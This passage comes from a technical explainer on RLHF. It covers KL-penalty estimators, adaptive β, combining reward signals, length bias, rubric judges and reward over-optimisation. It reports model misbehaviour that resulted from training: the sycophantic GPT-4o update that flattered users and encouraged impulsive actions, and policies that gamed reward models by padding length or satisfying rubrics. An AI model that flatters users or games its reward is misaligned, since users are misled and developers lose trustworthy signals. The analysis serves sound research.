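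With K3 in the loss, the gradient for each token is (1 − u) × ∇log π, which is 0.2 for the first token and 0.45 for the second. The average, 0.300, is close to the correct gradient, but it is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), which swaps the two models. The two gradients nearly agree here because the policy is still fairly close to the reference model. Now suppose that training has moved the policy's probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01.

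| Estimator and placement | Average gradient on the first logit, policy (0.6, 0.4) | Average gradient on the first logit, policy (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the intended KL | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.64 |

K3 in the loss now pulls the policy back almost 13 times as hard as the intended penalty. Nearly all of that pull comes from the second token, which the policy samples once in 100 draws and which has a gradient of 68.3, compared with 0.007 for the first token. The penalty is therefore almost zero in most small batches and very large in a few.

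Using K3 in the reward is worse because its gradient has the wrong sign. The second token is 70 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, so its K3 value is 64.8. Subtracting this from the reward makes the policy even less likely to generate a token it already generates too rarely, which pushes it further from the reference model.

K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but using it in the loss gives the right gradient, because its derivative is K1 × ∇log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient, so that the logged KL estimate is also unbiased. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole responses, where the ratio u can be extremely large. It uses K2 because K2 contains only the logarithm of u, while K3 contains u itself.

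Swapping the two models also changes the optimal policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, the intended penalty gives optimal probabilities of 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559 for A, B and C. Tang and Munos's formula for the swapped penalty gives 0.159, 0.186 and 0.656. That policy is not obviously worse, but it isn't the one the developer intended. Tang and Munos call the practice a bug rather than a design choice, because the pull towards the reference model comes entirely from the term included in K3 to reduce noise.

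A penalty applied as a loss and differentiated token by token also ignores how each token affects later divergence, even with K2. A token may incur little penalty itself but lead into a passage where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly. Putting K1 in the reward accounts for this effect, provided that each token's return includes the penalties on the tokens after it, as it does in PPO.

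### How much the choice matters in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer. They used RLOO with five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

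Two of the four configurations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, trained stably. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β on both models, as its gradient would suggest. K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β on Qwen and at all but one on Llama. When it was stable on Qwen, it performed about as well as training with no penalty, which is consistent with its gradient averaging zero.

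Of the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, it gave Qwen 6.21% higher accuracy in relative terms on two mathematics tests, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. Llama's relative gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. In a shorter experiment at β = 0.1, putting K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss alone. That combination supplies both terms of the gradient (0.69 − 0.64 = 0.05 in the table), so the result supports the view that K3 in the loss alone did worse because it lacks one of them.

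Tang and Munos had found that the choice mattered much less. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH problems, also with automatic checks, and plotted the reward against the policy's divergence from the reference model. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, including at β = 0.001. Only K1 in the loss was clearly worse, because the policy diverged further to reach the same reward. They suggest that the first two curves were similar because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL were nearly equal.

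A large difference did appear in an experiment without any reward, where an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The divergence was large at the start. Using K3 in the loss reduced the intended divergence only a little. The correct token-by-token gradient did reduce it, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

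The two studies may also disagree partly because Shah and colleagues compared the configurations at the same β, whereas Tang and Munos compared them at the same divergence. At a given β, K3 in the loss may act as a stronger penalty than K1 in the reward. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy in every configuration Shah and colleagues tested, so some of the advantage of K1 in the reward might disappear if each configuration used its own best β. Shah and colleagues concluded that neither the policies' entropy nor their divergence from the reference model explained the gap.

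Neither study used a learned reward model. In RLHF, a penalty with the wrong gradient could matter more, because the penalty also has to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable. This is an inference from the mathematics, and these experiments do not test it.

### DeepSeek's correction to K3

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by ρ, the ratio of current to old policy probability that PPO clips. This corrects for the fact that a slightly older policy generated the responses. It also restores the missing term of the gradient, because ρ depends on the weights and the software differentiates it together with K3.

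On a fresh batch, ρ equals 1, so the correction leaves the penalty's value unchanged, but it does change the gradient. For the second token under the policy (0.99, 0.01), the gradient drops from 68.3 to 4.2 because the restored term, K3 × ∇log π, is −64.1. The new gradient is exactly what K1 in the reward gives for that token. The two gradients are equal in general because K3 + 1 − u = −log u, which is K1.

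The DeepSeek team's explanation of the original problem matches the example. When a token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, plain K3 gives it a disproportionate, unbounded weight. The resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later responses. The correction works token by token, so it still ignores a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the corrected K3.

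The correction matters more when the responses are older. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses may come from a version several updates behind. None of Shah and colleagues' four configurations has the right gradient in that setting. Still, when they trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle using such responses, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable, while training without a penalty became unstable.

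### Adjusting beta during training

A fixed β does not fix how far the policy drifts. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each measurement:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

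new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 15 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.100 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the measured divergence were 9 nats instead, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. β changes by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The limit stops one noisy measurement from disturbing training, but it also makes the controller slow to react to a sudden drift.

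If the reward model's scores double, β must also double to keep the KL divergence the same, and the controller makes this adjustment automatically. The developer still has to choose a target divergence, but a target in nats is easier to compare across reward models than a value of β.

Recent systems still adapt β during training. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits with PPO, multiplies β by an exponential function of the gap between measured and target divergence and keeps the result between fixed limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a student model for tokens that a teacher made more likely during its own reinforcement learning. The best fixed β differed for each pair of student and teacher. A high reward was often a bad sign, because the student could have drifted to text that had low probability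 under the teacher both before and after its reinforcement learning, where the ratio between the two probabilities is mostly noise. Adaptive β kept the student from simply maximising that reward.

### Resetting the reference model

In a long training run, the KL penalty can limit improvement as well as drift. Some developers therefore replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This resets the log-ratios to zero, so the policy can move just as far from the new reference model before it incurs the same penalty.

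The formula for the optimum shows how much resetting the reference model loosens the penalty. In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.559. If that policy becomes the new reference model, the reward multiplies its probabilities by exp(r / β) a second time, and the new optimum gives C a probability of 0.921. Training with β = 0.5 and no reset leads to the same policy. After n resets, each made at the optimum, the result is the same as dividing β by n + 1. Real runs stop short of each optimum, but repeated resets still remove any fixed limit on the total drift from the original model.

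*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with K3 in the loss and β = 0.001. The DeepSeek team replaced the reference model every 400 steps and trained the first version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following with β = 0.0001. As training went on, the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped rising, the team reset both the reference model and the optimiser, which stores running averages of past gradients. After the first reset, scores began to improve again with the other settings unchanged. Because the team reset both at once, it is unclear how much the new reference model contributed to the recovery.

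### Whether to drop the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have gone further and removed the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists several that removed it and a few that kept it. The table shows some of these attempts alongside other recipes from 2025 and 2026.

| Recipe | Main source of reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Automatic checks, with learned reward models near the end | K3 in the loss, β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |
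| *Scaling Up RL* | Automatic checks | K3 in the loss, β = 0.0001, occasional resets |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, MiMo, Skywork-OR1 | Automatic checks | None |
| Light-R1, Logic-RL | Automatic checks | In the loss |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Automatic checks and a generative reward model | Corrected K3 in the loss, weak or absent in some domains such as mathematics |
| *PowerGenie* | Automatic validation of circuits | PPO with adaptive β |
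| Do and colleagues' Advantage Matching | Automatic checks | Part of a squared loss on the log-ratio |

One argument for removing the KL penalty is that there is less need to keep the policy near the reference model when a program checks the final answer, because the policy has fewer ways to earn a high score with a bad response. Learning to reason at length may also require large changes to the policy. According to the survey, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty held back the growth of response length, and the Skywork-OR1 team found that it kept the policy so close to the reference model that accuracy on a competition mathematics test levelled off. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses.

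Shah and colleagues got similar results when training on fresh responses. In their mathematics runs, accuracy was highest at the lowest β, and when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no penalty did best. Their advice to use K1 in the reward therefore concerns how to apply a penalty and does not show that one is needed.

The NVIDIA team disagrees with removing the penalty, arguing that the case against it applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, which have to move far from their starting point. Its own model started from a checkpoint that could already reason coherently, and a small penalty kept training stable and stopped the policy from settling on a narrow set of answers too early. But Skywork-OR1's test used a larger model from the same family, also fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, and its results favored removing the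 penalty, so the starting point cannot be the whole explanation. The resets and the very small β in NVIDIA's recipe may have let the policy keep improving.

Papers use "KL penalty" to mean different things, which affects how to interpret evidence that GRPO collapses without one. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when the researchers removed the penalty and gave a reward only at the end of each attempt. The models were small and trained from scratch, with no reference model. The penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, so it served the same purpose as PPO's clipping and did not limit long-term drift.

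The first premise of the argument for removing the KL penalty does not hold when the reward model is learned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping the penalty, which is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced gibberish without the penalty, and Ivison and colleagues' runs did poorly at low β. Both results fit this account.

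The DeepSeek-R1 team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, since more steps with the preference reward could lead to the same problem. A weak KL penalty was evidently not enough protection over a long run, so the team also limited how long it trained with these models.

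*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that if the reward model is wrong, a policy that the penalty keeps close to the reference model is still maximising the wrong thing, and that developers would do better to correct the reward. The reward model is the cause of the problem, but developers can correct it only if they know something about where it is wrong. They can apply the penalty without knowing this, provided that the reference model's ordinary output is acceptable.

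## Combining, scaling and correcting reward signals

In the equations so far, r(x, y) has been the output of one reward model. In practice, developers usually compute r(x, y) by combining several signals, such as a preference model's score, a safety model's score, a format check and a length penalty. The policy gradient uses only the combined reward, so a mistake in how the signals are combined affects every update.

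### Centring, scaling and fixed penalties

The zero point of the scores normally has no effect on training, but it matters when some responses receive a fixed number instead of a score. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers story continuations cut off at a full stop, so they wanted the policy to write a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. Continuations without one in that range received −1 instead of a score. Summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 received the same penalty.

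On the team's normalised scale, a response with no full stop scored −1, one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the scores had averaged −3, the same −1 would have rewarded the policy for leaving out the full stop. Even with centred scores, a response that would have scored −2 gets a higher reward without its full stop. A very large penalty avoids this, but in algorithms that divide by the standard deviation, it shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. In a group with rewards of −100, −1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 43, so the advantages of the best and second-worst responses differ by only 0.05.

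Other systems rescale scores throughout training by subtracting a running mean of recent scores and dividing by their running standard deviation, σ. Dividing by σ also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the policy's responses become more alike and σ falls from 2 to 0.5, the KL penalty becomes four times weaker relative to the original scores, even with β unchanged.

Developers can also limit extreme scores. A cap replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself. In the three-response example, capping the scores of 0, 1 and 3 at 2 changes the optimal probabilities of A, B and C at β = 1 from 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559 to 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, so B overtakes C. A cap reduces the harm from one very high score, but all responses above the limit then get the same score. A squashing function such as the sigmoid preserves the order and narrows the gaps at the extremes. The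 sigmoid turns 0, 1 and 3 into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95, so C's lead over B falls from twice B's lead over A to slightly less than B's lead over A.

### Adding reward models together

Suppose a developer adds the scores of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for politeness. Both models have an average score of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 5 for politeness. Response P scores 2 for helpfulness, which is exceptionally good, and −3 for politeness, which is only a little below average. Response Q scores −2 for helpfulness and 3 for politeness. The sums are −1 for P and 1 for Q, so training favours Q, the unhelpful response. If the developer first divides each score by its model's standard deviation, P gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and Q gets −2 + 0.6 = −1.4.

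Unscaled sums typically behave this way. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the raw sum ranks a random pair of responses in the same order as the politeness model 94% of the time and in the same order as the helpfulness model 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the two models disagree about a pair, the sum agrees with the politeness model in 87% of cases. After scaling, the sum agrees with each model 75% of the time, and a developer who wants one model to count for more can give it a larger weight.

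*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert symbolic music into programs, warns that when GRPO sums several rewards, the one with the highest variance dominates the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't help, because the imbalance is already in the sum. The paper follows *GDPO* in normalising each reward within the group before adding them.

Separate normalisation also preserves information that ordinary GRPO loses. For example, in a group of two responses scored with two right-or-wrong rewards, one response might earn neither reward while the other earns one or both. GRPO normalises the total reward, so it assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. With separate normalisation, the advantages are ±0.71 if the second response earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both, so satisfying both criteria produces a stronger update.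 A final normalisation over the whole batch prevents the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

*GDPO* tested this only on automatic checks. With learned reward models, dividing by a small group's standard deviation would amplify noise in scores that barely differ. Dividing by a running standard deviation over many prompts puts the models' scores on a common scale without amplifying this noise.

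### Sparrow's reward

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, an early system that combined reward models in this way. Sparrow was a DeepMind dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. It was trained from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Raters did two separate tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies, and preference models learned from these choices. In the other, they tried to make the agent break a specific rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and then recorded whether it had. A rule model learned from these records to estimate the probability that the agent had followed any given rule. Sparrow had 23 rules, and its reward for a reply was

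reward = normalised preference score + average of the normalised rule scores − c × number of tokens − d if the reply has an invalid format

The constant c is much smaller than 1 and encourages concise replies, while d is much larger than 1. The preference and rule models have different output ranges, so Glaese and colleagues normalised them separately with a running mean and standard deviation. This does not guarantee them equal influence, because the formula as written normalises each rule's score before averaging. If the 23 scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, and preference would have nearly five times as much weight as the rules. Scores for related rules probably rise and fall together, which would reduce the imbalance.

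Training on preference scores alone greatly increased how often raters chose the agent's replies over those of prompted Chinchilla, but it also made the agent break rules more often when people tried to make it do so. Adding the rule scores or adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts lowered the violation rate, and doing both lowered it the most. With both, raters still clearly preferred the agent to prompted Chinchilla. The final Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations.

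Some of this tension is unavoidable, since an agent that always declines to answer is harmless but not useful. The preference data may also contribute to it. Glaese and colleagues note that many raters who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.

Sparrow could also sample eight replies and show the user the best one. For this choice, Glaese and colleagues multiplied the scores instead of adding them:

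selection score = σ(preference − average preference) × (product of the n rule probabilities)^(1/n)

The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so an extreme preference score cannot outweigh everything else. But the nth root weakens the penalty for breaking any one rule. With 20 rules, a reply that follows 19 of them perfectly and has only a 1% chance of following the last keeps 79% of its score.

### Weights and gates

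*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI combined two reward models in the safety training of GPT-5. One scored helpfulness, h, and the other scored compliance with a written content policy, s. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s, so a low score on either keeps the reward low.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A complete, harmful answer has a helpfulness score of h = 1 and a safety score of s = 0, while a curt refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Adding the scores gives 1.0 for the answer and a slightly higher 1.1 for the refusal, but doubling the weight on helpfulness would reverse the order. Multiplying them gives 0 and 0.1, and no weight on helpfulness can change that order. A safe reply that offers general information or a useful alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the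 helpfulness score counts such indirect help, the policy receives more reward for this reply than for a curt refusal.

OpenAI's earlier method rewarded models for correctly refusing or complying. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained with the new method was safer than one trained with the earlier method on dual-use prompts, where the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. The new method also changed the supervised fine-tuning examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

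*GDPO* compared lowering a reward's weight with making it conditional on another reward. NVIDIA researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, so the policy tended to satisfy the length limit first, at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

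| Training | Correct answers (%) | Responses over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised accuracy with both algorithms, but more responses exceeded the length limit. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily loosened the limit, as intended. Here the gate was controlled by an exact check of the answer. A learned reward model that made errors would sometimes withhold the second reward from good responses and grant it to bad ones.

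### Length bias

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to give longer responses higher scores. Longer answers often contain more information, so some of this preference is legitimate, but a policy can exploit it by adding words. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (automatically generated dialogue preferences).

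"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" grouped responses into 20-token bands by length and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

In a controlled test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, 1 − |length / target − 1|. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 regardless of its content. Language models simulating annotators then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

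| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on the length formula worked about as well as training on the learned reward model on all three datasets. The simulated annotators may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT samples produced longer answers than training on the length formula but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive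 text. The result is better evidence of the weakness of those reward models, and of win rates as a measure, than of what users want.

One correction subtracts a charge for length from the reward. Singhal and colleagues used

new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N is a length that the policy should not exceed and σ is the running standard deviation of the rewards. If N is 200 and σ is 0.5, a 100-token response gains 0.25 and a 300-token response loses 0.25. On RLCD, this shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, training failed to raise the reward at all.

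Normalising rewards with a running mean and standard deviation worked better on WebGPT. It cut the average response length from 230 tokens to 128, with a 49% win rate against ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the win rates were 46% and 41%. No change to PPO worked on all three datasets, and responses always stayed longer than the SFT model's.

Correcting the reward model itself is also difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. On RLCD, the same balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

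Later methods try to remove the influence of length while keeping accuracy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term when training the reward model, and reports that policies trained with PPO on this model did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a small model of how the score depends on length, because earlier corrections often assumed a linear relationship. This method improved results for DPO and for choosing the best of several samples, neither of which involves training a policy with reinforcement learning.

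### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Adjusting the reward cannot correct everything, because the reward model scores only responses to the training prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with PPO on customers' prompts, it got worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax and countered it by adding a term to the objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × E[log π(z)]

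Here z is a passage from the text used to pretrain GPT-3. The coefficients are β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. They multiply different quantities, so their ratio does not measure how much more one term mattered than the other.

The gradient of the last term raises the probability of each token in existing text, exactly as in supervised training. The term is not a reward, because the policy doesn't write the text and no model scores it. For every batch, the software computed this gradient and the PPO gradient one after the other and added them before updating the weights.

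The pretraining term also differs from the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model only on responses the policy generates to the training prompts. If few of those prompts are translation requests, the penalty does little to stop changes to the shared weights from making the policy worse at translation. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on a much wider range of text.

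The next table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompts included worked examples. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning, and SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1 score) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
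| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining term recovered all of the loss on the first two tests and most of it on the others. The recovery was less complete without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 64.3 on SQuADv2, PPO scored 43.7, and PPO with the pretraining term scored 59.9.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty alone could reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the usual value, scores on these tests did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. Adding the pretraining term with a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses with a much smaller drop in reward.

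Labellers' preferences changed little when the team added the pretraining term. The main drawback was that training took twice as long, because the team used eight pretraining examples for every training episode. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a signal can also weaken the ones already in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

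OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen without anyone lowering the primary signal's weight. Suppose a normalised primary signal is the whole reward, and a developer adds an independent signal with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the primary signal and the total reward falls from 1 to 0.71. Responses that score low on the primary signal can now earn a high reward by pleasing users. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or formula.

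OpenAI did not establish how much the new thumbs signal in the update contributed to the model's bad behavior. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

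OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI launched the model. Such trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial used some of the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting when that feedback was misleading.

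### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

OpenAI also says its reward signals are meant to cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written guidelines and liked by users. A single scoring network need not judge all of these. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines automatic checks with a generative reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* merges scores from rubrics, an overall judgement and code-based checks into one reward, and cites 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that such signals matter in large-scale training.

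A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response, often specific to one prompt. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a language model scores each report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The rubric score is the average of these marks, each divided by 4 and weighted by the criterion's importance. If a criterion with weight 3 gets full marks and one with weight 1 gets 2 out of 4, the rubric score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The total reward combines this score with rewards for format, citations and use of search tools, which have smaller weights.

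Judges can score video as well as text. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, without further human demonstrations.

A rubric makes the grading standard easier to inspect than a single learned score does, but a policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria without improving overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a setting where judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model.

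Human judgement enters these systems at different points, sometimes only indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics. The model earns a reward when its rubric ranks a report people preferred above one they rejected. It also receives a penalty of −1 for an invalid format and a quality score from a language-model judge, so only one of the three signals comes directly from human comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge to predict which response in a pair is preferred.

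*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge without new human labels. Several frontier models score a response against the same rubric, and the judge is trained to reproduce their median score on each criterion. If three models give 0.5, 1 and 1, the target is 1. The median reduces the effect of one model's mistake but preserves any bias that most of them share.

| Part of the reward | What supplies the judgement |
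|---|---|
| Preference model in InstructGPT or Sparrow | Labellers' comparisons of responses |
| Sparrow's rule model | Raters' records of whether the agent broke a rule |
| Thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update | Users' ratings |
| Rubric writer in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Human comparisons, a format check and a language-model judge |
| Judge in *Robust Rubric Rewards* | Frontier models' marks |
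| Rubric score in *DEEPRUBRIC* | A language model applying written criteria |
| Correctness and length rewards in *GDPO* | Programs |

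## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Any of these sources can cause a bad response to get a high reward, and training then makes that response more common. Suppose that in the three-response example, C's score of 3 is an error and its true value is −1, while the scores of 0 for A and 1 for B are correct. The reference model's responses have an average true value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.30. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces C 55.9% of the time. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.98, but the average true value falls from 0.30 to −0.26.

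In this example, the true value falls from the start because C is fairly common. If the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, the true value would rise at first.

| β | Average score | Average true value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | −0.14 | 1.95 |

At β = 1, most of the change is a shift from A to B, which improves true quality. At β = 0.5, C becomes dominant. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving.

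Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a reward model learns accidental features of its training comparisons and does worse on new comparisons of the same kind. Held-out comparisons reveal overfitting but can miss the errors that cause over-optimisation. In the second version of the example, the reward model is wrong about every pair that includes C. But 96% of the pairs of different responses sampled from the reference model consist of A and B, so the reward model's measured accuracy is 96%. The error starts to matter only when training the policy makes C more common.

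Human judgements can also be wrong. If labellers prefer C, a reward model that gives C a high score has predicted their preference correctly. More comparisons from the same labellers would not reveal the problem, and a larger reward model would not fix it.

### An experiment with a simulated judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

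They then optimised against each proxy using PPO and best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs mostly used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

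best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

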